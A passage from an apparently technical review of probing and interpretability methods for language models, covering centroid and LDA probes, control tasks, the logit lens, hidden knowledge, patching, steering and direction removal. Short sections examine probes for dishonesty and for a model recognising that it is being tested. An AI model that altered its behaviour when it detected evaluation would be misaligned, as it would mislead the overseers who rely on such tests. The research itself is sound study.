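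Results for single turns suggest that the amount of data matters more than this check implies. With only the 600 vectors from the first turn, the subspace improved the 30-persona score by 0.089 for Llama but lowered it by 0.005 for Qwen and 0.003 for Mistral. At turn 15, the gain for Qwen and Mistral was still at most 0.02. Their gains in the main table appear only when data from many turns are pooled.

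Before the analysis, Sun and colleagues had registered thresholds for what would count as a stable result. The persona and SST-5 results met the main one, which required a gain of at least 0.05 on personas and a smaller one on SST-5. Two other criteria failed for some models:

- The subspace gain should differ by no more than 0.05 between the first and last turns. Llama missed this narrowly, at 0.053.
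- The AUC within a fixed subspace should change by no more than 0.03 over the conversation. It fell from 0.942 to 0.871 for Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 for Mistral. Only Qwen passed.

The share of each vector's squared length in this subspace hardly changed, so in Llama and Mistral the personas became harder to tell apart without their vectors moving out of the subspace.

Each persona has one system prompt, which appears in both the training and the test conversations. A probe could therefore score well by telling the 30 prompts apart, without any general representation of personality. Rewriting the prompts for the test conversations would show whether the probe depends on them.

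The comparison also depends on how much tuning each method gets. Sun and colleagues fixed the main settings in advance and then checked that varying them made little difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran kNN, logistic regression and three other methods on hidden states from Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks. They tried ten settings for each method and used validation data to pick the winner for each task before looking at the test data. More candidates do not always help. When they added another family of probes, it won on the validation data for 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly.

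### Centroids and differences of means

Many recent studies use averages as a middle way between nearest neighbours and trained classifiers. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average vectors of two classes, the difference-of-means probe scores a vector x by

$$\theta\cdot x,\qquad \theta=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

This is closely related to the nearest-centroid rule. A vector is closer to μ⁺ than to μ⁻ exactly when

$$\theta\cdot x>\theta\cdot\frac{\mu^++\mu^-}{2}$$

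The two methods are the same classifier if the threshold is halfway between the averages. Both are linear probes whose weights come from subtraction instead of optimisation. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means "training-free", and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) says the calculation "requires no learning". Both descriptions are right that no optimiser is used, but every labelled example still affects θ.

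Class averages don't capture how coordinates vary together. Suppose the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Classifying by the difference of means uses only the first coordinate and is right 84% of the time. If the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.9, the second coordinate predicts most of the noise in the first, even though its average is the same in both classes. Classifying by the sign of x₁ − 0.9x₂ cancels most of that noise and is right 99% of the time.

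Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method from the 1930s, makes this correction. It uses the direction

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together within a class. If all coordinates vary equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ changes only the length of the direction. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) therefore describes the difference of means as a special case of LDA. The correction is expensive to estimate. For vectors with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than coordinates it has no inverse unless the researcher adjusts it.

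Logistic regression can also learn to cancel correlated noise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it can find a direction that separates the classes better than the line joining their averages. The drawback, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth*, is that the direction that best separates the classes may not be the one along which they differ. In the example above, the two are 42 degrees apart. Marks and Tegmark also prove that, with unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression finds the LDA direction.

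Marks and Tegmark compared the methods on true and false statements in three sizes of the 2023 model LLaMA-2. They fitted each probe to one or two sets of statements and tested it on others. The difference of means did worse than logistic regression in the smallest model and about as well in the two larger ones. In seven of eight comparisons, adding the difference-of-means direction to the hidden states changed the model's true-or-false answers more than adding the trained directions did.

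*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found similar results on medical questions in four models. The average AUC was 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the difference of means. On questions in the style of clinical notes, the difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. Training a classifier may therefore add little to a test that already averages over labelled examples, at least for some properties.

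### Results with few examples

Averages are easy to compute from very little data, which matters when one class is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty with as few as one positive example. One of their probes uses centroids and cosine similarity:

$$\text{score}(x)=\cos(x,\mu^+)-\cos(x,\mu^-)$$

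With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of balanced data raised the AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These figures are averages over the five best probes, so they do not show how well the centroid probe did alone.

The noise example shows why extra negatives could help a difference-of-means probe. With five examples of each class, the probe's AUC would be about 0.67. With 1,000 negatives, their average would have almost no noise, and the AUC would rise to about 0.74. The average of the five positives would be as noisy as before, which limits the gain.

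However, a good AUC does not guarantee good classifications. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, averaging leaves much more noise in the positive centroid, so it is further than the negative centroid from almost every vector. The nearest-centroid rule would label about 95% of true positives as negative. This does not affect AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The researcher has to set the threshold separately. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* does so by logistic regression, which adds one fitted number to a method that otherwise has none.

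### Directions that depend on the prompt

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, intended or not. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined this in studies of whether models recognise that someone is testing them. Researchers usually take the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test, subtract the average for prompts that look like ordinary use, and measure how well the resulting direction separates other prompts.

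Noël wrote six wordings for each side, combined them into 36 pairs, and put every pair around the same task text. In ten models, two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks cannot correct this, because averaging removes what varies between tasks and keeps what all the prompts on one side share, including their wording.

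The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël found that the correlation between model size and signal strength ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the pair of wordings, with 21 pairs giving a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are few for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families, one with six sizes. An earlier study that used a single wording could have reported either trend.

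Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to these directions. Manek had published scores for directions built from pairs of prompts, and Noël rebuilt those directions after randomly swapping the labels within each pair. The rebuilt directions, though meaningless, reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. This is partly because the usual measure takes the best result from all the layers, which favors directions that score well by chance.

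The prompts labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUC of 0.993. Almost any direction that responds to format would do well on this data. Noël studied only differences of means, but a trained probe would have the same problem because it would learn from the same prompts.

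### When cosine ranks models backwards

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, report a case in which higher cosine similarity went with worse performance. They studied a vision-language model that produces several vectors after processing an image and before answering a question. Training pulls these vectors toward the embeddings of the relevant part of the image, and researchers often use their cosine similarity to those embeddings as a measure of quality. They trained five variants of a 3-billion-parameter model, along with a linear probe that predicts the correct answer from the hidden state just before the model answers.

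| Variant | Cosine to target | Probe accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Noise added in training | 0.556 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| Target removed midway | 0.464 | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| Two-stage training | 0.777 | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| Three-stage training | 0.769 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

Across the five variants, task accuracy correlates at −0.94 with cosine similarity and 0.98 with probe accuracy. Nearly all of both correlations is due to the difference between the first three variants and the last two. Among the first three, the correlation is 0.73 with cosine similarity and close to zero with probe accuracy. Three points are too few to support a conclusion, but the study is better read as one comparison between two kinds of training than as a trend over five models.

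The two measures also use different vectors. The cosine score uses the intermediate vectors, while the probe uses the state from which the model is about to produce its answer, so a close link between that state and accuracy is expected. When Zhang and colleagues applied the probe to the last intermediate vector instead, its accuracy fell to between 32.5% and 41.9% (chance is 25%), and its correlation with task accuracy fell to 0.20. The intermediate vectors apparently contain little information about the answer, so their similarity to a target is a poor guide to performance. This result suggests caution in choosing the vector and target, but it provides little evidence about ranking labelled examples by cosine similarity.

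### Cues that trained probes exploit

A probe's higher score is evidence about the embeddings only if the probe uses the property in question. *Model Internal Sleuthing* ran control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to Llama and Qwen2.5. Its probes predicted either a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, or its lexeme, the dictionary form of the word ("walk" for "walked"). The control version of each task gave each word form a random label. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy, in per cent, at increasing depth in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

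| | Layer 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Inflection, random labels | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| Lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Lexeme, random labels | 86.7 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 63.2 |

The probe predicts inflection from layer 0 almost as accurately as from later layers, but it does nearly as well there with random labels. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, is therefore only 4 points. The layer 0 vector depends only on the token, so the probe can memorise that "walked" is a past tense just as it can memorise an arbitrary label. A quarter of the way through the model, selectivity reaches 52 points, mostly because accuracy on random labels falls. Accuracy on real labels improves by only 6 points.

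More flexible probes were usually less selective. Halfway through BERT-base, a small neural network predicted inflection slightly better than the linear probe (98.3% against 97.7%), but its selectivity was 42 points, compared with 56 for the linear probe. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the network was more selective than the linear probe on inflection at every depth reported.

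The linear probe in this study needs no step-by-step training. Its weights come from a single formula,

$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where X contains the embeddings, Y the labels, and λ limits the size of the weights. For two classes and centred data, setting λ to zero gives the LDA direction. A calculation in closed form can therefore memorise words too, and a centroid probe with the same words in its training and test data needs a control task as well.

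Low selectivity can also mislead when the task itself is to recognise the word. Chinese words hardly inflect, so most lexemes have a single form, and predicting the lexeme is almost the same problem as predicting a random label for each form. In Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe identified Chinese lexemes with accuracies from 77.6% to 98.3% across layers, while its selectivity stayed at about zero. This low selectivity reflects the design of the control more than any weakness in the embeddings.

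A control with random labels can show that a probe is memorising, but not that it relies on a cue correlated with the real labels. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in one direction for "larger than" and in the opposite direction for "smaller than". A probe fitted to the "larger than" statements could therefore get the "smaller than" statements backwards. They suggest that such probes may detect something like close association. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are strongly associated, which correlates with truth in a plain statement and with falsehood when the statement contains "not". Fitting probes to statements and their opposites together generally improved accuracy on other datasets. The difference of means needs this precaution as much as logistic regression does, because averaging preserves any cue correlated with the label.

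## Whether the model expresses and uses what its embeddings encode

A probe or a similarity test can show that a model's vectors for "bank" differ between sentences about rivers and sentences about money, which is evidence that the embedding contains information about the word's sense. It doesn't show that the model can express this information, for example by predicting "fishing" after the river use and "loan" after the money use. It also doesn't show that the model's computation relies on the information, so that removing it from the vector would change the predictions. For presence itself, Marques and colleagues distinguish senses that a trained classifier can recover from senses that the model's own geometry already separates.

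### Reading the model's own predictions

Researchers can test expression without adding parameters, because a language model already has an output layer that turns its last vector into a probability for every token. The simplest test is a fill-in-the-blank query such as "The capital of France is". An encoder gets a mask token at the end, while a decoder continues the text. A right answer is evidence that the model can express the fact, although it may be a lucky guess. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, because another wording might have worked, or the probability may have been split between equivalent answers such as "NYC" and "New York City".

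To test grammar, researchers usually compare two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A decoder computes a sentence's probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability. The sentences share most of their words, so the effects of topic and vocabulary largely cancel.

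Both tests use only the final output. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, also works on earlier layers. It takes the vector $h_\ell$ at layer ℓ and applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. At the last layer, it is the model's actual prediction. In a decoder, the prediction is for the next token, so applying the lens at "bank" shows which tokens might follow it, and the researcher has to infer the sense of "bank" from those.

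If the right answer appears at an earlier layer, the vector there contains it in a form the output layer can decode. If it doesn't appear, the layer may still contain the information in a different arrangement. The tuned lens learns a small adjustment for each layer to try to correct for this, so it is no longer parameter-free.

### Hidden factual knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) tests whether models encode more facts than their outputs reveal. For each question, it scores a set of correct and incorrect answers and defines knowledge K as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden states. The model has "hidden knowledge" if its hidden states give a higher K than any score based on its outputs.

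The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model graded them. The researchers added the correct answer if the model had not generated it. They trained a logistic regression probe, using other questions, on the hidden state after a question and answer. They compared the probe with three output scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the token "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

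One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
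| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe scores both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so it orders all eight pairs correctly. As a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5, it would reject all six answers, because it scores each of them below 0.5. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in its 1,000 attempts.

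The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the model had not generated the correct answer once, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one.

K compares answers only within a question, so the probe cannot score higher by recognising which questions are easy. But the probe learned from labelled answers, while the output scores involved no training, and this may account for part of the gap. The gap also depends on the prompt. Asking for "True" worked better than the other output scores in every case and explains why Llama's gap is small. A better prompt might reveal more of what the model knows, so the results show a gap only for the three output scores that Gekhman and colleagues tried. Choosing among the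 1,000 answers with the probe raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### Grammaticality and probability

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for grammar. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the last token's vector. They then tested the probe on three collections of sentences made to test grammar and compared it with the average log probability per token. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for two of their six models.

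| | Llama-3.1-8B, probability | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | OLMo-3-7B, probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, within pairs (accuracy) | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| BLiMP, all sentences together (AUC) | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, single sentences (AUC) | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

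Probability does fairly well within pairs but poorly when the sentences are pooled, because an unusual topic can lower a sentence's probability as much as a grammatical error does. The probe's lead over probability is therefore smaller within pairs, and it sometimes reverses. On sentences that leave out words the context supplies, Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities were right in 86% of pairs and the probe in 78%. When Wang and colleagues applied the English probe to Dutch pairs, probability again did better, at 84% to the probe's 77%.

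Probability also did better than the probe when both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe is therefore not just a more accurate measure of how likely a sentence is. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the sentence's probability was never above 0.47, and adding the probability as an input to the probe did not consistently improve its results.

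These results are good evidence that hidden states contain information about grammaticality that a linear probe can separate from plausibility. They are weaker evidence that the model cannot express this information, because a sentence's probability is not a judgment about grammar. Averaging over tokens also dilutes the effect of a single error in a long sentence. Scoring each sentence by its least probable token would show, without any training, how much of the probe's advantage comes from this dilution.

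### Analogies and the effect of position

The largest reported gap between a probe and a prompt comes from *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's narrative task, the model is given one short story and asked which others illustrate the same proverb. In the rhetorical task, it has to find phrases built in parallel in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die".

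Each method ranks a list of candidates, and the score is standard mean average precision, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The embeddings come from the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are much stronger commercial models from late 2025.

| | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.91 | 0.34 |
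| Small neural probe | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Prompting the same model | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompting Llama with 8 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance between phrases in the text | 0.98 | – |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small model encodes rhetorical parallels but cannot use them when prompted, and that it encodes narrative analogies only weakly. The last row casts doubt on the conclusion about rhetorical parallels. Parallel phrases are usually close together in the text, so ranking candidates by distance beats every method that uses a model. Embeddings can reflect position and shared context, so both cosine similarity and the probes could benefit from this cue. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove it.

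The prompted Llama models also seem to have been guessing. With one right answer among the 20 candidates in a prompt, a random order has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{20}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{20}\right)=0.18$$

With five right answers, the expected score is 0.35. McGovern and colleagues don't give the number of right answers for the narrative prompts, but on both tasks the two Llama models ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 45% to 49% of the time. The prompts and probes also used different sets of candidates. The matching narrative scores of 0.35 are therefore not evidence that the two methods reach the same knowledge. The rhetorical comparison would be much fairer if both methods used the same candidates, all equally far from the phrase in question.

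### Senses that reconverge while predictions diverge

Scott and colleagues compared similarity and prediction at every layer of three decoders. They used up to 167 pairs of sentences for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and up to 94 for words with related ones, such as "mouse". For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. They also applied the logit lens to both vectors and compared the resulting predictions P and Q by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

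$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical, and it grows when tokens likely under P are unlikely under Q. The table shows the results for unrelated meanings. Some divergences in the larger models were infinite, so Scott and colleagues report ranks for those models, where 1 is the largest divergence.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
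|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, average cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small, average KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, median cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, median KL rank | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, median cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, median KL rank | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The predictions continue to diverge in the late layers, although the vectors move partly back together. This can happen even with a vocabulary of two tokens. Suppose that in a middle layer the output scores are (1, 0) in one sentence and (0, 1) in the other. Their cosine distance is 1, and the KL divergence between the predictions is 0.46. In a late layer, the scores are (20, 15) and (15, 20). Their cosine distance is only 0.04, but the KL divergence is 4.9. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted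 probabilities, but it reduces the cosine distance between the two lists of scores.

GPT-2's results also show that reconvergence depends on where one measures it. For words with related meanings, the cosine distance between the scores produced by the output matrix kept rising, from 0.101 in early layers to 0.290 and then 0.410. Because the output matrix is a fixed linear map, the difference must already have been present in the hidden states, although the distance between them understated it. In Llama and Qwen, the distance between scores fell in the late layers, as did the distance between hidden states. Part of the rise in KL divergence may come from growing confidence, because two confident predictions can differ far more than two uncertain ones.

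Scott and colleagues propose that this pattern explains a 2024 finding by Capone and colleagues. When instruction-tuned decoders rated similarity for ambiguous words, their ratings moderately matched human ratings but correlated only weakly with the similarity of the models' own embeddings.

It is less certain that the distances measure sense. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the vectors for the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Llama's median distance was between 0.11 and 0.22 for these pairs, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for ambiguous words. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences for an ambiguous word have few words in common. Two unrelated sentences about river banks would be a better control, because they would show how far apart the vectors for "bank" are when only the context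 changes.

### Swapping and zeroing vectors

To test whether the late vectors matter, Scott and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Run sentence A and store the target word's vector at one layer.
2. Run sentence B and replace its vector at the same layer and position with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the prediction has moved towards that of sentence A.

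They measured the overlap between the ten most likely tokens after the swap and the ten most likely in sentence A. The ranges below cover swaps in both directions for words with unrelated meanings.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

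The study used only pairs whose predictions initially overlapped by less than 0.4, so the early swaps may have changed very little. The late swaps transferred nearly the whole prediction, although the vectors had become more similar by then. Vectors separated by a small cosine distance can therefore produce very different predictions.

However, the late result is weak evidence about sense in particular. If the prediction is the one at the patched position, it depends only on the final vector there, so replacing the vector near the last layer must transfer the prediction, whatever the two sentences are about. The middle layers provide better evidence, because many later layers could still have restored sentence B's prediction from the rest of the sentence.

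Some of the sentence pairs also don't suit decoders, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The words up to "bank" are the same, so a decoder computes the same vector for "bank" in both sentences, and swapping it would change nothing. The logit-lens experiment includes a similar pair, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which passed a check that the predictions differed in all three models. Predictions immediately after "pen" cannot differ, so the check must have used a later position, probably the end of the sentence. In other pairs the clue comes before the ambiguous word, as in "The grizzly bear". Separate results for those pairs would be much easier to interpret.

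Scott and colleagues also ablated a whole layer, setting its vectors to zero, and measured how much of the difference between the two sentences disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, ablating an early layer removed nearly all the difference in both vectors and predictions. In Llama, it removed 95% to 100% of the difference in predictions but never more than about 14% of the cosine distance, so the vectors still differed clearly when the predictions barely did. Scott and colleagues found no feature of Llama's architecture that would explain this. Ablation also puts a model in a state that ordinary text never produces, so the lost differences may reflect general damage to the model.

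### Inserting artificial words into BERT

Perturbed Masking hides words in the input to test what a model uses. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) instead inserts a pseudoword, an input vector found by an optimiser. A pseudoword can lie anywhere in the input space and isn't limited to the roughly 30,000 vectors stored for BERT's vocabulary. Many of the pseudowords behaved like words with only one sense. Experiments with slightly altered pseudowords suggested that whole regions of the input space are coherent in meaning.

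BERT can therefore respond to a single sense of a word, given the right input vector. The method is not parameter-free, because an optimiser fits every coordinate of the pseudoword. The evidence also comes from a small set of hand-built sentences, and according to the study, pseudowords will probably be less specific when the optimiser works from longer contexts. The results don't show whether BERT passes through a similar state when it reads an ordinary "bank".

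### Steering a model without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the logit lens with adding a function vector directly to the hidden states. A function vector is the average hidden state for prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average for prompts without any. Adding it while the model processes a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital.

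Nadaf tested steering and the lens on 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. Steering counted as successful if accuracy was above 10%, and the lens if, at its best layer, the right token was among its top ten predictions for more than 10% of the examples. Both succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had one of the widest gaps. With steering, it named capitals with 88.0% accuracy, while the lens found the answer for at most 5.6% of countries.

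The tuned lens closed only one of the gaps. Nadaf then trained a small neural probe, with a control task that used random labels, and recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. For the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-9B, the right answer was among the probe's top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for random labels. Without the control task, the probe's score of 82% to 88% on the colours of objects would have been misleading. The probe did at least as well with random labels, because ten guesses cover nearly all the common colours.

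Nadaf concludes that steering can work through information that no decoder in the study could read. The comparison has two weaknesses. The main lens readings come from runs without steering, so they show what the model was about to produce before it was steered. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs, the score for capitals in Llama still did not exceed 7.8%. But at the last layer the lens gives the model's own prediction, so any answer the model is about to produce has to show up there.

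A difference in scoring likely explains this. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared within the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. A model that continues with "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test and fail the lens test. Scoring both on the same token would show how many of the ten gaps are real.

### Removing one direction is not enough

To find out whether a model relies on a property, researchers often remove the direction that a probe uses. If $\hat w$ is that direction, with length 1, the new vector is

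$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Researchers try to remove a property from the embeddings and then run the rest of the model. If performance drops, they conclude that the model needed the property, and if it doesn't, that the model didn't use it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still in the embeddings.

Suppose a vector stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the model uses the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the vector still encodes y. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it relies completely on y.

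Jiang trained small four-layer models on three artificial tasks: tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even, tracking a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang then removed the probe's direction from the vectors and trained a new probe on them. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, removing the direction still reduced the transformer's performance by close to a third.

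A stronger method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats guessing. Removing many directions can harm a model whatever they encode, so Jiang compared the result with removing the same number of random ones. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing one direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set lowered it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 3.9%. The models therefore depended on information that the single-direction test had made look unused.

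The odd-or-even task gave similar results in two larger models that Jiang had fine-tuned. Pythia-160M lost 71% of its performance and Mamba-130M lost 89%, while removing random directions reduced performance by less than 3%. The removal was incomplete in most of these runs, so the models' true dependence may be greater.

On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate in layer 11, at 98.8%, but removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy most in layer 7, by 30 points.

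All this requires trained probes, and it guarantees only that linear probes fail afterwards. Using a difference of means instead of the probe's direction would remove the need for training, but the same limitation would remain because a difference of means is also a single direction.

### When similarity and use come apart

The four vectors (10, ±3, ±1) from the comparison of corrections for anisotropy also show that a model can use a difference that barely affects cosine similarity. Suppose the output layer ignores the first two coordinates and multiplies the third, which depends on sense, by 5 to get the log odds of "loan" over "fishing". The vectors (10, 3, 1) and (10, 3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but "loan" has a probability of 99.3% after one and 0.7% after the other. A model can therefore score low on sense separation and still use sense to predict words, if its output depends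 on a direction that contributes little to the vectors' length.

By contrast, position, the second coordinate in this example, determines which vectors are nearest neighbours, but changing it does not affect the prediction. Timkey and van Schijndel found dominant coordinates like this one in GPT-2 and XLNet.

Even a property that is easy to read from the embeddings can go unused. In one of Jiang's runs, a small Mamba model encoded whether the number of ones was odd or even. Removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the model performed the task as well as before. The model may have kept the information in a non-linear form, or it may not have used the linear copy to answer.
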